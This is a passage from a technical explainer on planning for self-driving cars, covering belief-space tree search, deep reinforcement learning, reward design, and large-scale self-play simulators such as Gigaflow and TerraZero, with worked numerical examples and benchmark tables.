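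Belief search tracks what the car would actually have observed. After a second of waiting, the probability would still be 0.75, so the car's best action would then be to edge over. Waiting first is worth 0.95 × 0.61 = 0.58, less than the 0.61 for edging over now, so the car edges over without waiting.

| Method | What the search assumes about the driver | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely state | certain to yield | merge |
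| Averaging (QMDP) | unknown now, known after one step | wait |
| Belief search | unknown until an observation reveals it | edge over |

Creeping forward at a blind corner works the same way. It takes a little time but reveals more of the crossing road. A planner that assumes it will see the whole road in a second anyway has no reason to creep. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, point out that neither of the simpler methods chooses actions in order to gain information, even when the best plan requires it.

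### How the trees differ

The planner can assume the most likely state and run ordinary MCTS from it. It can also average over possible states by starting each simulation from a different state drawn from the belief, but every node below the root then represents one fully known state.

In belief search, a node stands for a history of actions and observations, such as edging over and then seeing the driver slow down. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced the best-known version, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). Each simulation starts by drawing a hidden state from the belief, for example a driver who will not yield. The algorithm picks an action with the UCT rule, and the generative model returns the next state and an observation. The simulation then follows the branch for that observation. Rollouts and backups work as in ordinary MCTS.

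Simulations with yielding and unyielding drivers pass through the same node as long as their observations are the same. An action's mean return at that node therefore averages over both types, and the search has to choose one action for both. If the car edges over, the two types start to behave differently, and their simulations separate into different nodes. Edging over is valuable because the search can then merge in front of a yielding driver and hold back from an unyielding one. Silver and Veness proved that POMCP converges to the best policy if its starting belief is correct and the horizon is finite.

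Measured speeds and distances are continuous, so the search again needs progressive widening, this time to limit the number of observation branches. But each branch then contains only the state that created it, including that state's driver type, so below the root the search again acts as if it knew the type. In *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017), Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a modified version of POMCP with widening converges to the QMDP answer, so running it longer does not fix this.

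Their remedy is POMCPOW, in which a node can hold many states with different weights. Once the cap on branches has been reached, POMCPOW adds each new simulated state to an existing branch, such as "the car behind slowed to 24 m/s", and weights it by how likely that state was to produce the branch's observation. A yielding driver might get a weight of 0.6 and an unyielding one 0.05. The search then continues from a state drawn from the weighted set, so the node still represents uncertainty about the driver. The weighting requires a formula for the probability of each observation, which POMCP does not need. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, proved that a simpler algorithm with the same weighting can get arbitrarily close to the best policy with enough computing power. In 2020 there was still no such proof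 for POMCPOW itself.

DESPOT limits the tree by fixing the chance events in advance (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016). It draws a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. It then considers all action sequences, but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. With three actions, ten possible observations and five steps, a full belief tree has 24.3 million final nodes, while DESPOT with 500 scenarios has at most 121,500.

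DESPOT puts all the scenarios in one tree, so a single policy has to work for all of them. Planning for each scenario separately would be easier, but it would let the car use a different plan for each driver before it could tell the drivers apart. The single policy can still fit the 500 sampled scenarios too closely, for instance by relying on a gap that happens to open in most of them, so DESPOT penalizes larger policies. Ye and colleagues report that DESPOT ran in real time on a driverless golf cart among pedestrians.

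Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared the algorithms on an artificial test of information gathering, called Light Dark, and on a simulated motorway where the car had to make three lane changes. In Light Dark, an agent on a line must stop exactly at zero, but it can measure its position well only near ten. Each planner had one second per decision. The figures are mean rewards, and the two columns use different scales:

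| Planner | Light Dark | Three lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 30.9 |
| POMCP with widening | −7.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 36.0 |
| Averaging (QMDP) | −6.4 | not tested |

POMCPOW went to the well-lit area first and then returned to zero, while the other three headed straight for zero and often stopped in the wrong place. On the motorway, DESPOT did best, even though it cannot plan to gather information when observations are continuous. The car learned enough about other drivers just by driving among them, so a good search mattered more than a detailed belief. Belief search should help most where the car must act to get information, such as at a blind corner or beside a driver who reacts only when challenged.

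### What is it worth to know the other drivers?

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer measured how much a car would gain from having every driver's settings. In their simulation, the car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway, with up to ten other vehicles nearby. They compared four planners, all based on MCTS. One was given every driver's settings, and one treated every driver as average. The other two ran particle filters; one planned with the most likely particle, and the other with POMCP and progressive widening. They ran 500 simulations for each of six trade-offs between speed and hard braking.

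If an average of 0.5 hard brakings per run was acceptable, the all-knowing planner reached the left lane 9.0 seconds sooner than the planner that assumed drivers were average, cutting the time by 50 per cent. If both had to finish in ten seconds on average, the all-knowing planner had half as many hard brakings.

A filter's ability to recover this gain depended on whether drivers' traits were correlated. When all eight settings varied independently, POMCP recovered about half the gain, while the most-likely-particle planner did little better than assuming average drivers. When aggressiveness alone determined all eight, both planners recovered the full gain, because they could then infer the other settings from a driver's speed. Real drivers' traits are probably partly correlated.

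POMCP's advantage is harder to interpret because it ran 2,500 simulations per decision, while the other planners ran 500. POMCP with widening also tends to behave like averaging, according to the later proof, so its advantage probably came from considering several driver types rather than from planning to learn about them.

The 2020 study by Sunberg and Kochenderfer removes much of this doubt. It gave every planner 1,000 simulations per decision and ran 5,000 test drives for each setting of the trade-off. The car had to make the three lane changes within 1,000 metres, and a run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or fell below 15 m/s. Compared with planners that did not estimate driver types, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by half. One of those planners, which treated each driver's type as a new random draw at every step, drove safely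 but reached the left lane in at most 80 per cent of runs. Averaging did better than planning with the mean of the belief, and POMCPOW clearly beat averaging only when drivers' traits were unrelated.

Neither study provides evidence about collisions, because the simulated drivers always braked in time and the planner removed any action that would lead to a crash. Each simulated driver also stayed the same type throughout, whereas a real driver may be patient at one junction and impatient at the next.

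### Merging into dense traffic

In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, Isele (2019) simulated merges in which the average gap was as small as 2.4 metres, half a car length. The simulated drivers followed IDM until the self-driving car moved towards their lane. Randomly drawn thresholds then determined whether each driver ignored the car, sped up to block it, let it in, or blocked it first and gave way later.

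For each driver, Isele's planner estimates the probability that a merge in front of that driver will succeed, given how willing the driver seems to yield. The estimate starts at 0.5, rises each time the planner observes the driver yielding, and falls each time it observes the driver not yielding. A small search tree combines this estimate with the size and distance of each gap to choose which gap to try, and what to try next if the attempt fails. Suppose a distant gap offers a 60 per cent chance of success and a nearer one 40 per cent. A search one layer deep picks the distant gap, but a search two layers deep tries the nearer one first because the car can still try the distant one if that fails. The total chance of success is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76 per cent.

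For each of four ways of approaching the chosen gap, the planner then simulates what happens if the driver behind brakes and if the driver keeps going. It rejects any approach that leaves the car unable to return to its own lane if the driver keeps going.

| Average gap | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 15.2 s | 14.4 s | 14.4 s |
| 4.8 m | 11.2 s | 10.9 s | 10.9 s |
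| 9.6 m | 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |

The times are averages for completing the merge. Planning for a failed attempt saved 0.8 seconds in the densest traffic and no time in the lightest. Isele suspects that a third layer did not help because too much was unknown that far ahead. The experiment shows that the method can merge into tight traffic. However, it varied only the depth of the search and did not include a planner that ignored drivers' reactions, so it does not show how much the interactive model contributed. Isele also reports no collision rates.

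### Searching over whole driving policies

Haggenmiller and Olson (2022), in *Monte-Carlo Policy-Tree Decision Making*, make each branch of the tree a simple driving policy instead of a single action. The five policies are keeping to the left lane, keeping to the right lane, accelerating in the left lane, accelerating in the right lane, and slowing down. Every simulation starts with a particle that assigns an intention to each nearby vehicle based on that vehicle's heading, position in the lane, and speed relative to the car ahead.

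The planner changes ordinary MCTS in two ways. First, it tests the different first choices on the same particle. If the traffic in that particle happens to box the car in, any policy will look bad, so reusing the particle makes the comparison fairer when there is time for only a few hundred simulations. Second, it assigns each cost to the step where it arises. Suppose a lane change costs 4, and the two possible next steps cost 21 and 3. With equal visits, ordinary MCTS gives the lane change an average cost of 16. The new rule adds only the lower of the two next-step costs, which gives 7, the cost of changing lane and then taking the better next step.

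Tests of the planner used a simulated two-lane road with 13 other vehicles, each with a 5 per cent chance per second of switching to a randomly chosen policy. Each method was tested in 16,384 runs of 30 seconds. For similar computing time, the new planner had a clearly lower total cost than MPDM, which commits to one policy for the whole horizon, and EUDM, which allows one change. Most of the gain came from keeping closer to the target speed. Safety costs were similar, with MPDM only slightly less safe. The cars crashed in 0.44 per cent of the study's 589,824 runs, but this figure combines every method and setting.

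The tree branches on the car's policies but not on what the car observes, so the search cannot plan for the car to look first and then choose. Frequent replanning partly makes up for this.

### Road users hidden from view

A POMDP can treat a hidden road user like an unknown driver type. Some particles contain a cyclist behind a parked van and others do not, and the observation model predicts what the car would see from each position. According to *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026), a planner by Hubmann and colleagues accounts for possible hidden vehicles and what the car will be able to see later.

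Sampling can miss unlikely dangers. If the probability of a hidden car is 1 per cent and the planner runs 100 simulations, the chance that none of them includes the car is 37 per cent. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, give this problem as a reason not to rely on sampled beliefs. Their planner also builds a tree, but it tracks every position that a hidden road user could occupy, without assigning probabilities. It keeps a branch only if the car could still stop safely whatever a hidden road user did within set limits on speed and acceleration. Among the remaining branches, it picks the one that would be best if nobody appeared.

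One simulation tested the planner on a road with a blind crest. The car's target speed was 15 m/s, but near the crest it could see only 15 metres ahead. It needed 25.5 metres to stop from that speed, assuming a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s². To stop within 15 metres, it had to slow to about 11 m/s. A version that did not account for hidden vehicles kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. A version with a separate safety check braked hard at the last moment, whether or not a car was there, then accelerated sharply. The full planner slowed down early and could stop smoothly.

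Because the tree includes what the car will be able to see later, the planner can determine in advance that the car will need a lower speed. The test covered only one scenario, with movement along a single lane and perfect detection of everything in view. Another drawback of ignoring probabilities is that the planner slows the car as much for a crest on an empty country road as for one on a busy street.

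The car may also have seen a hidden road user a moment earlier. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case in which another vehicle blocks the car's view of a road user. An earlier learned system, SparseDrive, stopped tracking the hidden road user and planned a path across its future route. BeyondSight kept estimating the road user's position and left more room. A belief keeps such an estimate automatically, because its particles remain when the sensors lose contact.

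### Does the car expect too much courtesy?

Every planner in the three studies predicts that others will react to the self-driving car. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Such predictions help in dense traffic, but they can also make the car act as if other drivers will give way when they will not.

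The common driver models encourage cutting in. In the motorway studies, the simulated drivers always braked in time, so cutting in could never cause a crash, and the planner held back only because the reward penalised hard braking. Haggenmiller and Olson describe a run in which their car cut in fairly close to a vehicle coming from behind. They explain that its model predicted that vehicle's behaviour with high confidence and that the cost function did not penalise the manoeuvre.

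Estimating courtesy from behaviour can add to the error. Isele's planner attributes any change in a driver's behaviour to the self-driving car, so a driver who slows for a queue ahead can look like one who is yielding, which raises the courtesy estimate. A model trained on recorded traffic can make a similar mistake. People often merge after another driver has started to make room, so the model may learn that merging causes drivers to make room.

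The best evidence on overconfidence comes from the 2020 study, in which Sunberg and Kochenderfer made the simulated drivers more varied than the planner assumed. When the planner expected time gaps of 1 to 2 seconds but drivers kept gaps of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, it performed considerably worse. When drivers were less varied than expected, its performance barely fell. This suggests that reactive models are dangerous mainly when they allow for too few kinds of reaction, and that a planner should start with a wide range of driver types, including some who never yield. However, the simulated drivers in this test still braked to avoid every crash, and none of the three studies compared the same planner with and without reactive predictions among drivers who refuse to yield.

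Isele's rule of always keeping a way out protects the car even if it misjudges another driver's courtesy, but only against responses that the planner simulates. A driver who speeds up to close the gap, instead of braking or continuing at the same speed, could still catch the car halfway across the line.

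## How does deep reinforcement learning produce a driving policy?

Deep RL does most of its computation before the car is on the road, whereas MCTS works out each decision from scratch while the car is moving. In training, a simulated car drives for the equivalent of months or even millennia, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine its output) so that actions with high returns become more likely. On the road, the software only has to run the trained network once per decision.

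Some of the algorithms used in driving research train the network to estimate the return of each action, while others train it to output action probabilities directly.

### Q-learning with a neural network

The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind developed to play Atari video games, estimates Q(s, a), the expected return of action a in state s. The network receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and outputs an estimate for each action. The car usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to discover alternatives. Hoel's highway agents with three and six actions used a version of DQN.

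Every step of driving yields a situation *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and a next situation *s′*. From these, DQN computes a target for its estimate:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions *a′* in the next situation. Training reduces the squared difference between *y* and Q(s, a).

Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry and the network estimates a return of 8.0 for moving left. The car moves left and receives a reward of 0.9. In the new situation, the network's highest estimate is 8.6, for keeping the lane. With γ = 0.95, the target is 0.9 + 0.95 × 8.6 = 9.07, so the algorithm changes the weights slightly to raise the estimate for moving left from 8.0 towards 9.07. If the move had ended in a crash with a penalty of −10, the drive would have stopped, so the target would have been −10.

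MCTS updates its values with nearly the same formula, but it estimates the value of the next situation by simulating further ahead. DQN takes that value from its own network, whose estimates are mostly wrong at first. Accurate estimates spread backwards from events that produce large positive or negative rewards. Once the network has learned that every action leads to a crash when the car is too close and moving too fast to stop, its highest action value for that situation is low, and training passes this low value back to the action that brought the car there.

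DQN uses two techniques to train reliably. It stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it, because successive moments of one drive are almost identical. It also computes the targets with an older copy of the network, since otherwise every update would shift the target as well as the estimate. Even then, the targets tend to be too high because they use the maximum estimated value over the available actions. If three actions are all worth 5 and the network estimates 4, 5 and 6, the target uses 6 instead of 5. The maximum is also hard to compute when the actions are continuous, such as steering angles.

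### Policy gradients and the advantage

A policy-gradient method trains a network that outputs probabilities, such as 70 per cent for keeping the lane, 20 per cent for moving left and 10 per cent for braking. During training the car draws its actions at random from these probabilities. The algorithm then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage:

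A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A second network, the critic, learns to estimate V(s). Suppose it predicts a return of 5.0 when the car is behind the lorry, and the car moves left and receives 6.5. The estimated advantage is +1.5, so the algorithm raises the probability of moving left in similar situations. On an empty road where the critic predicts 9.0, moving left for the same return of 6.5 gives an advantage of −2.5, so the algorithm lowers the probability of that move. Without the critic, the algorithm would raise the probability in both cases. It would still learn eventually, because better actions would get larger increases, but much more slowly.

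The algorithm changes the weights in the direction of A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s), averaged over many steps. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which changing the weights most increases the log-probability of the action taken.

The return from a single drive is a noisy measure of how good an action was, because it also depends on everything that happened afterwards. For example, a lane change can be penalised for an unrelated crash half a minute later. The algorithm can instead add up the real rewards for a few steps and use the critic's estimate for the rest, but then errors in that estimate affect the result. A common compromise, generalised advantage estimation, takes a weighted average of estimates that use real rewards for different numbers of steps before relying on the critic.

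### PPO's clipped objective

A basic policy-gradient method uses each batch of driving for one update and throws it away, because the data describe the old policy and the policy has just changed. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes several updates from the same batch but limits how far they can move the policy. It tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action taken,

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

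and maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, and an old probability of 20 per cent for moving left, the limits are 16 and 24 per cent. If the advantage is +1.5, the objective rises with the probability up to 24 per cent and is flat after that, so this sample stops raising the probability. If the advantage is −2.5, the sample stops lowering the probability at 16 per cent. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the probability has risen to 30 per cent although the advantage is negative, the unclipped term is smaller, so the algorithm can still correct the mistake.

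Clipping does not guarantee small changes, because updates for other situations can still shift the probabilities in a given situation. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained Roach, an older PPO planner for the CARLA simulator. Roach's original settings use 960 updates per batch, compared with 16 in the usual settings for Atari games. When they raised Roach's learning rate to the Atari level but kept the 960 updates, its driving score fell from 22 to 2 out of 100. With the full Atari settings, it rose to 33.

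### Why the practice takes place in simulation

A policy that starts from random weights crashes constantly at first and improves slowly. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, tested their policy at several stages of training. In the test, an obstruction on a motorway forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million simulated steps, the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past the obstruction. All the cars got past reliably only after 100 billion steps, by which time the policy had driven 90 million kilometres.

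No company could collect that experience safely on public roads. In simulation, crashes hurt no one, and the software can run thousands of copies of the world at once, each starting in a different situation. Most of these simulators leave out camera images to run faster, and give the policy the positions and speeds of other road users directly. The policy therefore trains on much cleaner information than a real car's sensors would provide. It also learns whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that only works because of the simulator's errors.

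### How a badly weighted reward goes wrong

Suppose a car at a roundabout earns 5 points for getting through and loses 100 for a crash. Early in training, when it crashes in 10 per cent of attempts, it can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 points from driving and 0 from standing still, so it learns to stand still. With practice it might crash in only 1 per cent of attempts and earn about +4 points on average, but it never improves that much because it has stopped driving.

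Jaeger and colleagues observed a more complicated version of this with Roach's reward, which adds up points for matching a desired speed, position and heading. When they increased the number of samples in each update from 256 to 1,024, the policy stopped driving on many routes, because a parked car still earned full points for position and heading and lost only those for speed. The policy also sometimes learned to sit through a green light and wait for the next red. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward there, and CARLA's lights have long red phases and short green ones. In most training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down when it approached a green light.

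Their own reward, CaRL, is based on a single quantity:

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward in situations such as when the car is speeding or driving uncomfortably. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1. A route is worth at most 100 points, so the car cannot collect endless reward by waiting. Early in training, a car that crashes after 5 per cent of the route still earns about 4 points, more than it would by standing still. With T = 100 it would earn −95, which is why Jaeger and colleagues keep T small.

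A car that crashes mainly loses the reward for the rest of its route, so a crash near the destination is penalized only slightly. This problem was obvious in the nuPlan simulator, where simulations always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route early. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for every moment without a major infraction.

The simple reward gives the car fewer hints, and with small batches it did worse than Roach's reward. The figures are CARLA driving scores, averaged over five training runs:

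| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Larger batches allow training on many computers in parallel. When the number of training samples increased from 10 million to 300 million, the CaRL policy's score rose from 31 to 64. On the same routes, an imitation planner scored 62, and a rule-based planner with advance information about the kinds of incident it would meet scored 73.

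A reward can also make a car drive too aggressively. Suppose merging now instead of waiting for a larger gap saves time worth 3 points, and the reward includes a crash penalty of 100 but no penalty for making others brake. If the simulated driver behind fails to brake only once in 1,000 merges, merging now is worth about 2.9 points, and the car learns to do it every time. If real drivers fail to brake once in 20 merges, it is worth about −2. Either a penalty of 5 for forcing another driver to brake hard or simulated drivers who sometimes refuse to brake would remove the incentive in the simulator.

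### Who drives the other cars

A driving policy has to be trained among other vehicles, and the simplest way to supply them is to replay recorded traffic. The recorded cars move exactly as the real ones did, but they do not react to the self-driving car. If it brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind may drive into it. A policy trained this way gets no practice in negotiating with other drivers, and little practice with difficult situations, because most recorded driving is uneventful.

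Vehicles that follow IDM do react, but all in much the same way, so a policy can overfit to them, as the Waymax paper reports.

In self-play, the policy being trained also controls the other road users. These road users improve as the policy does, so the traffic becomes more demanding without anyone writing harder scenarios. Every simulated car also produces training data. However, the policy may learn to interact well only with copies of itself. For example, two copies meeting in a narrow street might learn that the faster car goes first. This rule works in training but fails with a human who expects the car on the clear side to have priority. Developers counter this problem by varying how the copies behave or by adding other kinds of traffic.

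Self-play does not always help. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learning car in mixed traffic with self-play versions, in which up to ten of the surrounding cars ran the same policy. It reports no consistent advantage for self-play, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built Gigaflow, a simulator and training system for large-scale self-play. Its policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of human drivers.

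The training maps are eight road networks from CARLA with 136 kilometres of lanes between them, which the simulator stretches, shears and mirrors to make 128 variants. Up to 150 road users start at random places on a map and head for random destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, each of them observes:

- its own speed, steering angle, acceleration, size and position in the lane, and the speed limit
- a coarse map of the lanes up to 200 metres away, with the distance from each point to the next goal
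- a detailed outline of the nearest road edges, with points about a metre apart
- nearby stop lines and traffic lights
- the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres.

The self-driving car cannot observe where the other vehicles are going, how hard they are accelerating or what rewards they are pursuing. It chooses from 12 actions, each combining one of four rates of change in forward acceleration with one of three in sideways acceleration.

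The reward adds points for reaching goals, making progress and staying centred in the lane, and subtracts them for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable movements, driving against traffic, reversing and running red lights. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws a different set of weights for every road user and gives them to the policy as an input. One car may be penalised heavily for collisions, while another is rewarded mostly for reaching its goal. A single network therefore learns a range of driving styles, and an engineer can later select a cautious one by changing the input, without retraining. The simulator also varies the size and handling of each road user, so the same network controls pedestrians, cyclists, cars and lorries. A small share of the simulated drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles or brake for no reason.

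Each road user observes only its own weights, so the policy has no direct information about its neighbours' driving styles. It also has no memory, so it cannot infer from a driver's past behaviour whether that driver is patient, as a planner with a particle filter can. It therefore has to choose actions that work reasonably well with drivers of any style.

Discounting can distort a car's behaviour at traffic lights. Suppose a goal worth 10 points lies just beyond a red light, running the light carries a 5-point penalty, and γ is 0.95 per second. Running the light yields 5 points and waiting 10 seconds yields 6.0, so the car waits. If the light stayed red for a minute, waiting would yield only 0.5, so the car would run it. For this reason, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. Because the policy has no memory of how long the car has been waiting, the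 car also waits at the much longer red lights in the benchmarks.

The policy and the critic are separate networks with three million weights each. A small network first processes each map point and each road user separately. The system then keeps the largest value of each feature across the set, so the order of the inputs makes no difference. PPO trains both networks, and the system skips uneventful moments from which the policy would learn almost nothing.

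Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training, and it beat the best earlier planner on all three. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 with reactive traffic and collided in 15 of 1,118 scenarios. On Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097, or 0.4 per cent. The researchers judged nearly all the collisions on both benchmarks to be unavoidable. The benchmarks use different traffic and scoring rules. For instance, nuPlan ignores red-light violations, while CARLA penalises them almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The CARLA result is a weaker test of generalisation than the other two because the training maps were altered versions of CARLA's towns.

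In Gigaflow's own simulator, the trained policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents on average. This figure is not comparable to the average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, because every road user in the simulated test ran the same policy, with its weights set to put safety first.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and that moving such a policy to a real car will require further techniques. They largely left out perception and did not explicitly model which road users a parked van or a building would hide. They also leave open how much recorded human driving could improve the result.

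### Results since Gigaflow

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow with an open-source simulator, PufferDrive, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), at the company Applied Intuition, improved on Gigaflow with *TerraZero*. They argue that Gigaflow's training world lacks things that any real driver meets, such as roadworks, crashed cars and people crossing mid-block. TerraZero takes its road layouts from real maps and fills them with random traffic. The simulation includes copies of the policy, IDM vehicles whose driving style changes, rule-based planners, traffic cones, pile-ups and jaywalkers. The policy trains with PPO and a reward modelled on Gigaflow's, again without human driving data.

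Wu and colleagues list these scores for nuPlan's usual test set with reactive traffic, and for InterPlan, which modifies nuPlan scenes to add roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes:

| Planner | Method | nuPlan | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 77.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | rules | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.7 | 25.8 |
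| FlowDrive | imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | RL | 90.6 | not reported |
| Gigaflow | self-play | 93.8 | not reported |
| TerraZero | self-play | 94.2 | 70.9 |

PDM-Closed simulates several versions of IDM and picks the one with the best predicted score, and SPDM does the same with more candidates. On ordinary nuPlan scenes, TerraZero's lead over Gigaflow is too small to mean much. Its lead on InterPlan is large, and a single policy produced both scores. However, Wu and colleagues adjusted the policy's reward inputs separately for each benchmark, and the training traffic resembled InterPlan's scenes. The result therefore shows that practising unusual situations helps, but it is weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to include. On a larger InterPlan set, the policy scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault but only 67 for progress, its weakest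 component, often failing to get past the obstacle.

The choice of training maps made little difference when Wu and colleagues trained separate policies on maps from different cities and datasets. Each policy did about as well on unfamiliar maps as the policies trained on those maps. Policies also learned to drive on the left without specific instruction.

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, released the first open-source version that matches the benchmark results of Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero. They trained their agents only on CARLA maps, using one graphics processor instead of Gigaflow's eight. Other researchers can now train such a policy themselves, which makes the central result easier to check. Gigaflow moves pedestrians and cyclists with the same model as cars, whereas self-play in *SHRED* (2026) gives each kind of road user its own way of moving,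 rewards and goals.

### Self-play from camera images

All these policies receive a list of objects, while a real car receives images. Realistic images are too slow to produce for billions of training steps, so *Pictura* (2026) draws a simplified perspective view from each car's position. Plain PPO trained a policy on these drawings that performed almost as well as policies that receive exact positions. Real camera images still look very different from the drawings.

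*Argus* (2026) offers a way to close that gap. A policy first learns through self-play from simple drawings of the road, lanes, road users and traffic lights, with some practice in recorded scenes towards the end. An image network pretrained on ordinary pictures then converts both drawings and camera images into lists of features. A drawing and a camera image of the same scene give similar features, so the policy needs only a little more training to use the camera.

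The self-play stage covered 5 million hours of driving. After adjustment on 2.2 hours of reconstructed camera views, Argus beat the best earlier camera-based planner, which had learned from 1,800 hours of driving, on one test set of AlpaSim, a simulator with realistic images. With 25 hours of views, Argus beat every camera-based policy in the comparison, by 5.8 points on that test set and 4.9 on nuPlan scenes. These tests also took place in simulation, but they answer part of the objection that self-play cannot cope with real sensors, because the driving skill carried over and only the link between images and objects had to come from camera data.

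### Learning from human drivers

The main alternative to RL is imitation, in which a network learns from recorded situations to predict what the human driver did next. Imitation needs no reward and no simulated traffic, and recordings contain habits that are hard to write into a reward, such as leaving a junction clear or keeping a comfortable distance when passing a cyclist. A car that drives like a person is also easier for other people to predict.

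Small errors compound when a network learns to drive from recordings. The recordings show good drivers in the situations they get into, so if the network drifts half a metre to the right, it reaches a position that hardly appears in the data, and its next prediction is worse. If it makes such an error in 1 per cent of steps and never recovers, it will drive badly in an average of 37 out of 100 steps, compared with one if it recovered immediately. An RL policy has already been in those positions during training and has learned how to recover. NVIDIA offers simulator training to companies for this reason. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, also from NVIDIA, describes errors that simulator training reveals and fixed recordings do not.

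The nuPlan results fit this explanation but do not prove it. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the recorded traffic with reactive IDM vehicles, the imitation-based Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.6 to 82.7, while CaRL's fell only from 91.3 to 90.6. But the human driver's path lost even more points than Diffusion Planner, so some of the imitation planners' loss may come from the mismatch between IDM vehicles and real ones.

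RL can use human data without copying it outright. One method first trains an imitation policy on recordings and then trains a second policy with RL, subtracting a penalty whenever its action probabilities move away from those of the first. HR-PPO and SPACeR both do this in self-play. Wu and colleagues compared their results on a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated road users match real ones, with higher scores for more realistic behaviour:

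| Method | Human driving data | Realism, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | none | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.038 |
| HR-PPO | as a guide | 0.716 | 0.668 | 0.044 |
| SPACeR | as a guide | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.036 |
| TerraZero | none | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.006 |
| CAT-K | imitation | 0.766 | not reported | 0.060 |

Imitation produced the most human-like vehicles, but they collided ten times as often as TerraZero's. TerraZero matched SPACeR on vehicles without using human data. It was clearly behind on pedestrians and cyclists, probably because road rules and lanes determine much less of how people walk and cycle than of how they drive. The case for combining the methods is therefore strongest on streets that cars share with pedestrians and cyclists. In rare situations, however, the penalty still pulls the car towards the imitation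 policy, which is a poor guide there because the recordings contain few examples.

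## What is gained by combining search with a learned policy?

In the motorway exit task, plain search often left the truck in its lane because the tree never grew deep enough to contain the whole manoeuvre. A trained network picks an action at once but does not check where that action leads in the surrounding traffic. When the two work together, the network guides the search towards promising branches and estimates the value of situations at the edge of the tree, and the search can correct the network's choice before the car acts.

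AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go in 2017 without using human games, also trains its network on the results of the search. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn produces better training data. In 2019, Hoel and colleagues were the first to extend this loop to highway driving.

### How the network guides the search

For each traffic situation *s*, the network has two outputs. One is a prior probability P(s,a) for every action, and the other is V(s), an estimate of the return. At each node, the search picks the action with the highest value of

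Q(s,a)/Q_max + c · P(s,a) · √(N(s) + 1) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Q(s,a), N(s) and N(s,a) are the mean return and the visit counts, as in UCT. Dividing by Q_max, the highest possible return, keeps the first term at 1 or below, so the same constant *c* works for different rewards. Unlike the UCT bonus, this bonus is proportional to the prior. The motorway example from the UCT section, again with c = 0.5, shows the effect:

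| Action | Prior | Visits | Mean return | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.30 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.725 |
| Move left | 0.60 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.097 | 0.757 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.546 |

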